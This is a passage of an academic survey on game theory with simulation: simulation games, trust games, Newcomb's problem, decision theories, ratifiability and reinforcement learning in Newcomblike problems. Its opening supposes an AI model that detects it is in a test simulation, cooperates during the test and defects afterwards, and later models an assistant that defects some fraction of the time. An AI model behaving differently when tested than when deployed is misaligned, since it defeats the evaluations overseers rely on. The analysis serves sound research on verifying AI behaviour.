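Suppose Bobble shares some of the assistant's source code, so that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the assistant in isolation and see what it will do. The assistant must not be able to tell that it is in a simulation, or at least must not be able to act on that knowledge. Otherwise it could cooperate in the test and defect afterwards.

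Alice and Bobble cannot settle on her always checking and it always cooperating. If Bobble always cooperated, Alice would save $7,000 by trusting it blindly, and if she always trusted it blindly, Bobble would defect. So in the equilibrium with trust, both randomise.

Let *d* be the probability that Bobble defects. Alice's expected payoffs are:

- trusting blindly: 25 × (1 − *d*) − 100 × *d*
- simulating: 25 × (1 − *d*) − 7

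Alice does equally well by trusting blindly and by simulating when 100 × *d* = 7, so Bobble must defect 7% of the time. Bobble gets 25 by cooperating, whether or not Alice simulates it. By defecting, it gets 150 if she trusts it blindly and nothing if she simulates it. Cooperating and defecting therefore give it the same average payoff when she trusts it blindly with probability 25/150, or 1/6, and simulates it with probability 5/6. On average, Alice then gains 16.25 and Bobble 25.

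The same calculation works for other costs.

| Cost of simulating | Bobble defects | Alice simulates | Alice's gain | Bobble's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5/6 of the time | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 5/6 of the time | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 15% | 5/6 of the time | 6.25 | 25 |
| 20 | 20% | 5/6 of the time | 0 | 25 |

Alice never simulates Bobble if the cost is above 20. Below that, a lower cost doesn't make her simulate more often, because how often she simulates depends on how tempted Bobble is to defect. Bobble, however, defects less often as the cost falls, so Alice gains $1,250 for every $1,000 that comes off it. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in simulation games generally, a small change in *c* leaves the predictor's strategy unchanged and changes the agent's linearly, except at a finite number of costs where the equilibria change abruptly.

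Being able to predict makes trust possible here but does not guarantee it, because the old equilibrium still exists. If Bobble defects at least 72% of the time, Alice would find a cooperative assistant in at most 28% of her simulations. Simulating is then worth at most 0.28 × 25 = 7 to her, so she has no reason to pay for it. She leaves without simulating Bobble, who then has no reason to defect less often.

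The same benefit arises in any game where the commitment outcome is better for both players than every equilibrium of the original game, and where the agent never cares how the predictor chooses between equally good responses. If simulating the agent lowers the predictor's payoff by a small enough amount, such a game gains an equilibrium that both players prefer to all the old ones.

### A predictor that always checks

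Now suppose Alice instead follows a fixed rule. She always pays the $7,000, then trusts Bobble if the simulation shows that it will cooperate and walks out if not. Bobble then gets 25 by cooperating and nothing by defecting, so it always cooperates, and Alice gets 25 − 7 = 18.

Alice would therefore gain 1.75 by committing to always check. While she is free to skip the check, Bobble defects 7% of the time, and 7% of a profit of 25 is 1.75. But always checking is not a best response to the behaviour it produces, because once Bobble is sure to cooperate, Alice would rather skip the check and save the $7,000.

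The rule and the player also make different mistakes. The rule never trusts a defector, but the player does when Bobble defects and she has not looked, which happens about 1.2% of the time. She therefore responds correctly in almost 99% of all cases, but only five times out of six when Bobble defects.

In Newcomb's problem the difference is much larger. Suppose the predictor receives the accuracy payoff and can give up 0.01 of it to see which boxes the agent takes. If she takes both with a small probability *q*, a predictor that fills the box without looking is wrong with probability *q*, so looking is worth *q*. The predictor is willing to look only some of the time when *q* is 1%, because it is then indifferent between looking and not looking. As in Weber's game, the agent is indifferent between taking one box and taking both if the predictor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing her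 choice.

In this equilibrium, the predictor fills the box without looking 99.9% of the time. The agent expects $1,000,000, as she would by one-boxing against Newcomb's rule, but here a two-boxer nearly always finds the million too. The other two equilibria each give the agent only $1,000. In the simpler one, she always takes both boxes, and the predictor never looks and always leaves the closed box empty.

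The predictor prefers that simpler equilibrium, where it gets 1, to the one where the box is usually full and it gets 0.99. Alice wants a forecast because she makes money only if she can trust Bobble. Newcomb's predictor has no such reason if it cares only about being right, since it does just as well with an agent it can count on to take both boxes.

### Seeing only the probabilities

The simulations described so far reveal what the agent will actually do, even if it decides by tossing a coin. This may be too much to assume. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, consider a predictor that can learn only the agent's mixed strategy. Alice now deals with a robot that Bob sends to act for him. She can pay to find out how likely the robot is to take each action, but she cannot predict the output of its random number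 generator.

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, Bob could send a robot that plays each option a third of the time. Alice would win every game if her simulation showed the robot's next move, but a simulation that showed only its probabilities would not help her. Bob could instead choose at random, before the game, between a robot that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors. Either simulation would then reveal the move. What Alice can learn therefore depends on whether the random choice is made before or after she inspects the robot.

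This matters a lot for trust. In their trust game, Alice can lend Bob $100,000, which he can use to make a $40,000 profit. The payoffs are again in thousands of dollars.

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose simulating Bob lowers Alice's payoff by 2. If the simulation let her see his actual act, there would be an equilibrium like the one with Bobble. Bob would defect 2% of the time and Alice would simulate 80% of the time. On average, Alice would gain 17.6 and Bob would gain 20.

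If Alice sees only the probabilities, that equilibrium no longer holds. Instead of sending a robot that always cooperates, Bob would do better with one that cooperates 99% of the time, because Alice would still expect 18.8 from trusting it and so would not walk out. He can lower the probability further for the same reason. At 85%, she expects 2 from trusting the robot, which only just covers what she paid for the simulation. But she cannot get that money back by walking out, so Bob can go down to 100/120, or about 83.3%, where trusting and walking out are equally good for her. He can stop just above this point if she might walk out when the two are tied. Such a robot earns him about 33.3 if she trusts it, compared with 20 for one that always cooperates.

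Alice can work out in advance that she won't profit from trusting any robot Bob would want to send. She couldn't recover the cost of a simulation, so she won't pay for one. She won't trust blindly either, because Bob would then send a robot that always defects. So she walks out, and both get nothing.

Kovařík and colleagues extend this result to every game in which the agent sees the predictor's move before acting and never chooses a response when another would be better for both players. In these games, letting the predictor see the agent's probabilities never adds an equilibrium that both players prefer to the existing ones.

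### Threats that the predictor would not carry out

The collapse depends on both papers' assumption that, after a simulation, the predictor always best-responds to what she has learned, and so never carries out a threat that is not credible.

Suppose that Alice could instead threaten to walk out on any robot that was not certain to cooperate, much as Nozick's predictor withholds the million from anyone who randomises. Bob would then have no reason to send a 99% robot, and the two could return to gains of 17.6 and 20. In this Nash equilibrium, Alice would simulate 80% of the time and trust blindly otherwise, while Bob would choose a robot that always cooperates with probability 98% and one that always defects with probability 2%.

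Like the accurate blackmailer, Alice would never have to carry out her threat, because Bob would never send a 99% robot. But if he did, she would lose an expected 18.8 by walking out, so she would rather trust it. A predictor that followed a fixed rule would not have this problem. The table shows how much the results depend on how the predictor is described, even though the payoffs and the cost of 2 stay the same.

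| Predictor | Alice's gain | Bob's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Player who can pay to see the act (equilibrium with trust) | 17.6 | 20 |
| Player who can pay to see the probabilities | 0 | 0 |
| Rule: always look at the probabilities, then best-respond | −2 | 33.3 |
| Rule: always look, and trust only a robot certain to cooperate | 18 | 20 |

Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that excluding such threats limits how widely their results apply, and suggest relaxing the assumption in later work. The assumption is reasonable for a single encounter with a stranger. It seems less suitable for a company that inspects thousands of robots and wants a reputation for strictness, because the company may gain more from later robots than it loses by turning one away.

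### Partial trust

Alice can also protect herself without threats if she has a good enough alternative to trusting Bob fully. Suppose she can run the business through a jurisdiction with higher taxes and more secure banks. Both sides earn less this way if the robot cooperates, but the robot can steal less if it defects. The robot cannot tell how much she trusts it.

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
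|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts fully | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice trusts partially | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Bob still prefers a robot that cooperates slightly less than always, but he now has to stop sooner. Let *p* be the probability that the robot cooperates. Full trust is at least as good for Alice as partial trust if

20 × *p* − 100 × (1 − *p*) ≥ 10 × *p* − 25 × (1 − *p*).

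This simplifies to 85 × *p* ≥ 75, so *p* must be at least 75/85, or about 88.2%. If Bob went any lower, Alice would switch to partial trust and he would earn less. At this threshold, she expects 5.88 from either kind of trust, so she now has a profit from which to pay for a simulation.

Alice also needs a reason to simulate. If Bob always sent the 88.2% robot, she could get the 5.88 by trusting it partially without simulating. In equilibrium, Bob therefore sometimes sends a robot that always defects. Simulating takes 2 from Alice's payoff but saves her 25 whenever it reveals such a robot, so she is indifferent about simulating if Bob sends one 2/25, or 8%, of the time. She simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise trusts the robot partially. When she simulates, she fully trusts the 88.2% robot and walks out on the one that always defects. On average, Alice gains about 3.4 and Bob about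 17.2.

That is much less than Alice would get if she could see the act itself, but it is better than nothing for both. It works because partial trust offers Alice a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust. She stands to gain 10 or lose 25 under partial trust, compared with 20 or 100 under full trust. If partial trust instead halved every payoff, so that she stood to gain 10 or lose 50, the threshold would return to 83.3% and she would again have no profit to pay for a simulation. Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which also requires Bob's payoff from full trust to be high enough that he does not settle for partial trust.

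Simulation can also help when the players have to coordinate as well as trust each other. Suppose Alice and Bob can do business in either of two places and earn nothing if they choose different ones. Even if Alice is sure that Bob's robot will be honest, she still has to find out where it will go. In the trust game, by contrast, a simulation is worthless once she is sure that the robot will cooperate.

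### When the ability to predict does harm

A predictor can be worse off for being able to predict, even if predicting is free and optional. For example, in the small game we used to introduce the commitment outcome, Row gets 2 in the Nash equilibrium but only 1 if Column moves first and Row sees the move. If Row can simulate Column for free, there is a second equilibrium in which Row gets 1. If someone pays Row 0.5 each time she simulates Column, only that second equilibrium remains, and Row ends up with 1.5. She would have been better off refusing the offer, but only if Column knew that she had refused.

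Simulation can also harm both sides. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, one person proposes a joint project that would bring each of them 100. The second person would keep the profit in an account with a random four-letter password. If the first person guesses the password, she ends up with 200 and her partner with −10. If she guesses wrongly, she goes to prison, which is worth −999 to her. With 456,976 possible passwords, she won't try, so the project goes ahead. If she could simulate her partner, she could learn the password and take the money, so he would refuse the project and both would miss out on the 100.

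However, if a simulation that reveals the password costs less than 100, she would gain by paying for it and stealing the money. Her partner can foresee this and has little reason to agree. If refusing gives both of them nothing and she must decide whether to simulate before her partner answers, we can calculate how often the partner still agrees. Knowing the password gains her 100, but only if her partner agrees to the project. At a cost of 5, she is therefore indifferent about simulating when her partner agrees 5% of the time. She then expects 5 and her partner 0, instead of 100 each.

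Both players do better here if the predictor sees only probabilities. She would learn that every password was equally likely, which she already knew, and the project could go ahead. Kovařík and colleagues build on this example to show that in some games, letting the predictor see the probabilities can benefit both players, while letting her see the act cannot. Giving the predictor better information therefore does not always lead to more cooperation.

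Sometimes an intermediate cost of simulation is best for both players. Suppose that, if Alice agrees to play, Bob chooses between a joint project like this one and a guessing game, in which she wins 150 if she names the number he has picked from a huge range and loses 150 if she doesn't. If she can't simulate him, he will choose the guessing game, so she stays out. If she can simulate him at no cost, he stays out, because she would win the guessing game or steal the profits of the project. At a cost of 101, she wouldn't simulate him just to steal, since stealing brings her only an extra 100. But if he chooses the guessing game, simulating him improves her result by 300. Bob therefore chooses the project almost every time, and Alice simulates him a quarter of the time to keep him from switching. Alice gains nearly 100 and Bob about 75.

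Kovařík and colleagues prove that, when the predictor sees only probabilities, it is NP-hard to decide whether simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players than any they had without it. A fast way to decide this for every game would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. The proof combines a puzzle about networks with two copies of a trust game. Simulation always makes a good outcome possible in the trust games, but the players may already have had one just as good without it, and finding out requires solving the puzzle.

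When the predictor sees the act, the corresponding question is similarly hard in general. But if simulating lowers the predictor's payoff only slightly and there are no coincidences among the payoffs, the time needed to find every equilibrium grows in proportion to the size of the payoff table. The hardness results therefore rule out a fast method that works for every game, but they don't rule out solving most small ones.

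### Other kinds of looking

Before anyone proposed simulating AI systems, economists had studied games in which one player can give up some payoff to observe another's action. Kovařík and colleagues credit Felix Várdy with analysing the same kind of game in 2004, though he studied the value of commitment to the agent, not whether both sides gain. In other models, the predictor gives up some payoff for an unreliable signal, or gives up more for a better chance of learning the agent's action.

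They also cite work by Eric Chen, Alexis Ghersengorin and Sami Petersen, who distinguish two benefits of simulating an AI system: it can show what kind of system it is (screening), and it can give the system a reason to behave well (disciplining). Alice's simulations of Bobble do both. She walks out when she finds that it will defect, and the chance that she will simulate it keeps it from defecting more often. Newcomb's predictor, as usually described, only screens, because it does not fill or empty boxes to influence anyone.

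In a simulation game, only one player can simulate the other. In a program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, each player delegates the decision to a program that can read the other program's code before acting. Both players are therefore predictor and agent at once, and nothing is deducted from either player's payoff for reading the code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes a practical version in which language models interpret the opponent's code approximately, so the programs don't have to prove anything about each other.

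Reading a program helps only if the reader would notice a change in it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves that if both players can change their programs without detection, the outcomes that programs can sustain without randomising are exactly the original game's Nash equilibria in which neither player randomises. In the prisoner's dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection. One player might submit a program that cooperates with any program that cooperates, but the other could replace a cooperating program with a defecting one that looks the same.

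## How the predicted agent reasons

In the games so far, the agent has usually considered only what her choice causes. Not everyone thinks she should reason this way. The theory of choice she follows affects whether she behaves the same way when we replace a response rule with a player.

### Three decision theories

An agent who follows causal decision theory considers only what an act causes, while one who follows evidential decision theory also considers what the act is evidence for. In Newcomb's problem, the causal agent therefore thinks the closed box is equally likely to be full whether she one-boxes or two-boxes, while the evidential agent thinks it is probably full if she one-boxes and probably empty if she two-boxes.

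Functional decision theory treats a choice as the output of a procedure that may also be running elsewhere, such as in the predictor's model of the agent. It recommends the output that would lead to the best result. If the agent's procedure led to one-boxing, an accurate model of it would too, so the predictor would have filled the box.

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, writes causal and evidential expected utility as the same sum with different probabilities. For each state *S* the world might be in, we multiply the value of performing act *A* in that state by a probability, then add up the results. An evidential agent uses the probability of *S* given *A*, while a causal agent uses the probability that *S* would have if she brought *A* about. The two probabilities can differ because, for example, owning a Rolex is evidence of being rich, but buying one makes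 a person poorer. If the agent is certain that her act has no influence on *S*, the causal probability is her current probability for *S*.

The next table shows what each agent does if the predictor is perfect.

| Agent's theory | Predictor acts first | Predictor sees the choice, then acts |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Takes both boxes, gets $1,000 | Takes one box, gets $1,000,000 |
| Evidential | Takes one box, gets $1,000,000 | Takes one box, gets $1,000,000 |
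| Functional | Takes one box, gets $1,000,000 | Takes one box, gets $1,000,000 |

Macé's follower sees the choice, so the choice now causes the box to be full or empty. That gives the causal agent a new reason to take one box. The other two agents already treated the contents as depending on the choice, so their behaviour does not change.

A causal agent would also commit to taking one box if she could do so before the predictor made its forecast, because the commitment would help cause that box to be full. She therefore agrees with the follower model about which commitment would earn her more, and disagrees only about what to do once the forecast has been made.

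Some evidential decision theorists would change the middle row. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) mentions two versions of the evidential theory that recommend taking both boxes. One relies on Ellery Eells's argument that an agent who knows her own inclinations learns nothing more from her act. The other, Richard Jeffrey's, requires a choice to be ratifiable.

For a functional agent, the rewriting is harmless only if she faces an actual predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast Newcomb's problem with a case in which a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them a fatal cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time, and smoking does not cause it. The agent values smoking at 1,000 and not dying of cancer at 1,000,000. The causal agent smokes. So does the functional agent, because the lesion does not predict her decision by reproducing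 her reasoning. The ordinary evidential agent abstains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion.

If a follower replaces the lesion, it watches the agent and gives cancer to 99% of smokers and 1% of everyone else. Smoking is now worth 11,000 on average and abstaining 990,000, so all three agents abstain. This is a change in behaviour for the functional agent, although the statistics closely resemble those of Newcomb's problem.

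Whether the follower model gives the right answer to Newcomb's problem is a separate question. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, discussing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, holds that taking both boxes is rational even though nearly everyone who takes only one leaves with a million. Someone who agrees with him needs a different game, whose solution is the choice a causal agent would make.

### Ratifiable choices and Nash equilibria

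The game in which neither side sees the other's move is a good candidate. The reason involves ratifiable choices. A choice is ratifiable if, once the agent is sure she will make it, it still looks best when she counts only its causal effects.

Let the predictor be a player with the accuracy payoff. It knows the agent's strategy, but if she randomises, it does not know how her random choice will turn out. The agent's ratifiable strategies are then the ones she uses in the Nash equilibria of the game without observation. The proof has two halves:

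- Suppose that a strategy *x* is ratifiable. An agent who is sure of *x* expects the predictor to use some best response to it, *y*. Since *x* is ratifiable, every act that *x* might produce is best for her given *y*. Each strategy is therefore a best response to the other.
- Suppose that *x* and *y* form a Nash equilibrium. An agent who is sure of *x* can expect *y*, since it is a best response to *x*. Every act that *x* might produce is then best for her, so *x* is ratifiable.

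The second half uses "can" to describe her expecting *y* because the predictor may have several equally good responses, and *x* may be ratifiable if she expects one of them but not if she expects another. The proof uses the accuracy payoff only to determine which responses are best, so it works for other payoffs too.

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes dominates taking one. Even an agent who is sure that she will take one box, and so expects it to be full, would therefore rather take both. This makes two-boxing her only ratifiable choice, and it is also what she does in the only Nash equilibrium.

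### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced a less stable problem. Death will come for the agent tomorrow, and she can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has already decided to go to the city where he predicts she will be, and she dies if they meet. If survival is worth 10 to her and Death has the accuracy payoff, the payoffs are as follows, with the agent's first.

| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
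|---|---|---|
| Agent stays in Damascus | 0, 1 | 10, 0 |
| Agent flees to Aleppo | 10, 0 | 0, 1 |

This is matching pennies, a game in which two people each show a coin and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. Neither staying in Damascus nor fleeing is a ratifiable choice, because once the agent is sure which city she will be in, she expects Death to be there and would rather be in the other.

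If the agent stays in Damascus with a probability above 1/2, Death goes there and she should flee for certain. If the probability is below 1/2, Death goes to the other city and she should stay for certain. At 1/2, Death is indifferent, and if he too is equally likely to go to either city, each city is worth 5 to her. Choosing each city with probability 1/2 is therefore her only ratifiable strategy and her part of the only equilibrium. Death is right only half the time against this agent, although he is supposed to be an excellent predictor.

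Making Death a follower changes her prospects only if he learns which city she has chosen, in which case she dies wherever she goes. If he learns only her probabilities, her best strategy is still to choose each city with probability one half, and she still survives half the time.

The match between ratifiable choices and equilibria also depends on Death best-responding. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 to the agent instead of 0. Death follows the rule of going to each city with the same probability as the agent. If she flees with probability *a*, fleeing is worth 5*a* + 10(1 − *a*) and staying is worth 10*a*. These are equal when *a* is 2/3, and fleeing with that probability is her only ratifiable strategy.

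If we gave Death the accuracy payoff instead, he would respond to that strategy by always going to Aleppo. He is willing to randomise between the cities only if she goes to each one half the time.

| | Agent goes to Aleppo | Death goes to Aleppo | Agent expects | Death is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death copies her probabilities | 2/3 of the time | 2/3 of the time | 6.67 | 56% of the time |
| Death has the accuracy payoff | 1/2 of the time | 2/3 of the time | 6.67 | 50% of the time |

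In both rows, the agent is indifferent because she thinks there is a 2/3 chance that Death is in Aleppo. The rewriting changes her behaviour but not her beliefs about Death or her expected payoff.

### Deliberating towards an equilibrium

By the early 1990s, Eells and Harper had written about the connection between ratifiable choices and equilibria, and Brian Skyrms had described deliberation as a process that can lead to an equilibrium. Skyrms's agent calculates which act currently looks better, becomes somewhat more confident that she will perform it, and then calculates again rather than deciding immediately.

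Suppose she starts 70% confident that she will stay in Damascus. She trusts Death's forecast, so she also thinks there is a 70% chance that he is there. Staying is then worth 3 and fleeing is worth 7, which makes her more inclined to flee. When her confidence that she will stay has fallen to 60%, staying is worth 4 and fleeing is worth 6. She stops adjusting at 50%, where staying and fleeing are both worth 5.

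This works because her confidence in Death's accuracy stays the same as she changes her mind. Fusco's condition is that the probability that the predictor foresaw an act, given that the agent performs it, is high and fixed. So the more likely she thinks she is to go somewhere, the more likely she must think it is that Death is there, even though she knows she cannot influence him.

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, adopts Skyrms's approach because he thinks a rational person should never be able to foresee regretting a decision. His main example, from Andy Egan, is a button that kills all psychopaths. Johnny would gain 10 by pressing it if he is not a psychopath and lose 100 if he is, since he would then die too. Johnny thinks there is only a 1% chance that he is one, so pressing is worth 8.9 to him. But he also thinks that 90% of those who would press it are psychopaths and that nobody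 else is. Once he is sure he will press it, the value of pressing falls to −89.

Pressing and not pressing tie when Johnny gives himself a 1/11 chance of being a psychopath, which means he is about 10% confident that he will press. (Arntzenius gives slightly lower figures for both, at which pressing would still be worth 1.) Arntzenius thinks a rational Johnny ends his deliberation in this state.

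In Arntzenius's theory, Johnny's "mixed decision" is a state of mind in which he is 10% confident that he will press the button. It does not involve a random device that presses the button 10% of the time. People seldom have such a device, and having one would give Johnny new options and so a new decision problem. The theory therefore evaluates his confidence in each act rather than the acts themselves, which Arntzenius admits is odd. But this lets him claim in *No Regrets* that standard game theory follows from his theory under certain conditions.

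James Joyce accepts a similar process of deliberation but rejects the ban on regret. He thinks rationality requires only that an agent maximise causal expected utility in light of all her evidence about what her acts are likely to cause. When staying and fleeing are equally good by that standard, she may do either. If she flees, she will soon think that Death is in Aleppo and wish she had stayed, but this regret does not make fleeing irrational.

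In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) tentatively sides with Joyce. Plommer argues that, in many of these cases, Arntzenius and David Wallace's solution depends on an incorrect way of calculating expected utility.

Joyce and Arntzenius can agree on what the agent believes at the end of her deliberation, but neither tells us which city she will go to. This is a serious gap if we want to use a game to predict her behaviour. Suppose she settles every tie by choosing the city that comes first in the alphabet. She will go to Aleppo, and a predictor that knows her habit will be waiting there. If she also knows her habit, she can't honestly remain 50% confident that she will stay in Damascus.

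Tossing a coin would close the gap, but a causal agent never strictly prefers to toss one, because she values the toss at the average of the two cities, which can't be higher than the value of the better city. An evidential agent has a clear reason to toss the coin if Death can't foresee how it will land. She would then survive half the time, whereas choosing a city outright would be strong evidence that Death will be there.

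Even if the agent can remain undecided, she may be punished for it. In an example by Schwarz, Death predicts correctly only 60% of the time, but his sister kills anyone who finishes deliberating without knowing what they will do. Picking a city seems sensible, since it gives the agent a 40% chance of surviving. Yet neither choice is ratifiable, because an agent who was sure of going to one city would think the other had a 60% chance of being safe.

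### A bet that loses on average

So far, indecision has only been awkward for a causal agent, but *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a sale in which it leads her into a bad bargain she could have refused. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the agent may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the agent would not buy. The seller's predictions are right 75% of the time.

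Whichever box the agent buys has only a 25% chance of containing the money. The box is worth $0.75 on average, so an agent who pays $1 for it loses $0.25 on average. Agents that follow evidential or functional decision theory buy nothing.

A causal agent reasons that each box is already either full or empty. The seller predicted that she would buy at most one box, so at least one contains $3. She must therefore give one of the boxes at least a 50% chance of being full, and she expects a profit of at least $0.50 from buying it. After buying it, she agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

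Oesterheld and Conitzer then add an earlier offer. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the sale takes place on Tuesday. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel the sale if the agent pays $0.20. The agent cannot bind herself on Monday to buy nothing on Tuesday, and she expects to buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so she pays. She is certain to lose $0.20, although she could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

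The seller does not need to be very good at predicting. If she is right 51% of the time and puts $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3, the agent loses about a cent on average but still expects to make at least a cent.

This looks like a problem for the match between ratifiable choices and equilibria. To check, suppose that a predictor with the accuracy payoff fills the boxes and that the agent can randomise. Buying nothing is never her best response, because at least one box always looks worth buying. In the only Nash equilibrium, she buys each box half the time, the predictor is right half the time, and she makes an average profit of $0.50.

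The causal agent is therefore safe in equilibrium, and the match still holds. But she is safe only because the predictor has become no more accurate than chance, whereas in the story it is right 75% of the time. A causalist who relies on the equilibrium must claim that nobody could predict a rational agent that well.

Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that some agents are bound to be predictable, such as a deterministic computer program whose code the seller can read. Even an agent who can randomise may never do so, because causal decision theory allows her to break ties another way. The seller could also copy Nozick's predictor and leave both boxes empty if she expects the agent to randomise. Then no choice is ratifiable. An agent sure of randomising would rather buy nothing, and one sure of buying nothing would rather buy a box.

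That last change lets the causal agent avoid the loss, since she may suspect that the seller expected her to randomise, and therefore buy nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer prevent this by letting the seller watch for a coin toss and empty the boxes if there is one. Tossing a coin would now cause the boxes to be emptied, so a causal agent will not do it. She picks a box without a coin and loses money on average, as before.

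Causalists can point out that evidential agents sometimes do foreseeably badly too. In one of Arntzenius's examples, Mary must bet on every game in a series between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and the Yankees win 90% of them. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win it. If Mary is an evidential agent, she always bets on the Red Sox, because that bet wins more if she is going to win and loses less if she is going to lose. She loses $0.70 a game on average, whereas a causal agent bets on the Yankees and gains $0.70.

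Mary has to bet but the buyer can walk away, so the buyer's loss is harder to excuse. But a causalist could avoid that loss without giving up two-boxing. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest an agent who considers several sets of probabilities and judges each option by the set that is worst for it. Under one set, the first box is probably empty, and under another, the second is probably empty, so she buys neither. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more under every set, so she still takes both.

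The difficulty disappears if the seller fills the boxes after seeing the purchase. A causal agent then knows that any box she buys will be empty, so she buys nothing. As in Newcomb's problem, changing the order of moves leads her to the choice that an evidential agent makes in the original version.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

An agent need not follow any of these theories on purpose. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different acts, receives numerical rewards and gradually chooses higher-reward acts more often. Researchers usually assume that the reward depends on the situation and the act. Bell and colleagues allow it to depend on the agent's policy too, including how likely she is to choose each act.

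Suppose a trial has self-driving cars drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, and other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is. Careful driving may do well in the trial. But once people know that the cars are always careful, other drivers may cut in front of them, and the careful policy does worse than the trial suggested.

In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, a full box is worth 10 and taking both boxes adds 5. The probability that the predictor fills the box equals the probability that the agent one-boxes. If she one-boxes 90% of the time, her average reward is 9 when she one-boxes and 14 when she two-boxes. She therefore learns to two-box more often, which makes the box more likely to be empty. When she one-boxes only 10% of the time, the averages are 1 and 6, so two-boxing still looks better. She ends up always taking both boxes and getting 5, although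 she would have got 10 by always taking one.

This is an instance of a general theorem about agents that estimate the value of each act. The theorem applies if such an agent's policy settles down, her estimates become accurate, and she comes to choose only the acts with the highest estimates. The policy she settles on is then one that a causal agent could ratify, even if she has never heard of causal decision theory.

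She usually has to keep trying every act for her estimates to be accurate. An agent who stops experimenting has to meet a weaker condition, that all the acts she still performs pay equally well. Always performing the same act meets this condition, so she could one-box indefinitely if she never found out what two-boxing pays.

Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards and the changes from one situation to the next depend continuously on the policy, but the agent may not reach it. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each act half the time, and a learner that nearly always picks the act with the highest estimated value can't settle on it. For learners that can mix, Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three acts in which choosing all three equally often is the only ratifiable policy. Near that policy, further learning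 tends to push the learner away, and they prove that a broad class of learners almost surely never settles.

In experiments by Bell and colleagues, learners sometimes settled on fixed probabilities and sometimes did not. In the version of Death in Damascus with the safer Aleppo, they ran a learner whose choices start out nearly random and become less so over time, with at least 20,000 runs for each speed at which the randomness faded. When it faded slowly enough, the learner reliably came to flee with probability 2/3. They also tried rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies the learner's probabilities, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. The plotted runs, five for each of two kinds of learner, kept moving between the three options. Bell and colleagues conjecture that these learners never settle, but have not proved it.

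If the opponent in a symmetric game always uses the agent's own policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when two players who both use it are in a Nash equilibrium. In general, however, Bell and colleagues' environments follow response rules that need not maximise anything. For instance, the researchers doubt that utility maximisation describes human drivers well, because most people probably do not reason rationally about rare events such as crashes.

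The learner takes both boxes because this predictor responds to her policy. Bell and colleagues note that most versions of Newcomb's problem have a predictor that forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, and an agent who cannot randomise unpredictably. This is an ordinary learning problem. If the predictor is accurate, she usually finds the opaque box full when she takes only that box and empty when she takes both, so she learns to take one. The same learning method can therefore lead to either choice, depending on what the predictor responds to.

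Later work explores other ways for an agent to consider her own policy. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) let the environment simulate the agent and respond to what she would do in hypothetical situations. They argue that an agent must be able to reflect on herself to do well across many such environments, so her average performance can measure that ability.

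*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) concerns causal agents whose policies determine those of other parts of the world, including copies of themselves. Such an agent may be unsure which copy she is. Suppose the predictor simulates her, and she assigns probability *h* to being the simulation, whose choice determines whether the real box is full. If she cares about the real agent's money, one-boxing has an expected gain of *h* × $1,000,000 and an expected cost of (1 − *h*) × $1,000. She then has a causal reason to take one box if *h* is above about 0.001, even though the predictor acts first.

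*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that compares whole policies instead of single acts. It judges each policy by its worst result across the possibilities it cannot assign probabilities to. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the open box holds $1 and the closed box holds $10 or nothing. The agent took only the closed box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is also the cutoff that Lewis's formula gives for these amounts. The paper reports that the agent also found the best policy in Death in Damascus.

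This agent one-boxes, unlike Oesterheld and Conitzer's pessimistic causalist, because it counts the predictor's response to a policy as part of the policy's value. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so its caution probably had little effect on the result. This also left it nothing to learn in Newcomb's problem, so the experiment does not show that an agent could learn to one-box from its rewards when the predictor responds to its policy.

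## Keeping the game and changing its counterfactuals

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player would gain by changing strategy alone. Each player assumes that if she had chosen differently, the other would still have done what he did. Some theorists keep the players, the payoffs and the order of moves but reject this assumption. They suppose that if she had chosen differently, he would have too, even if he had already moved.

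### A bargain that nobody enforces

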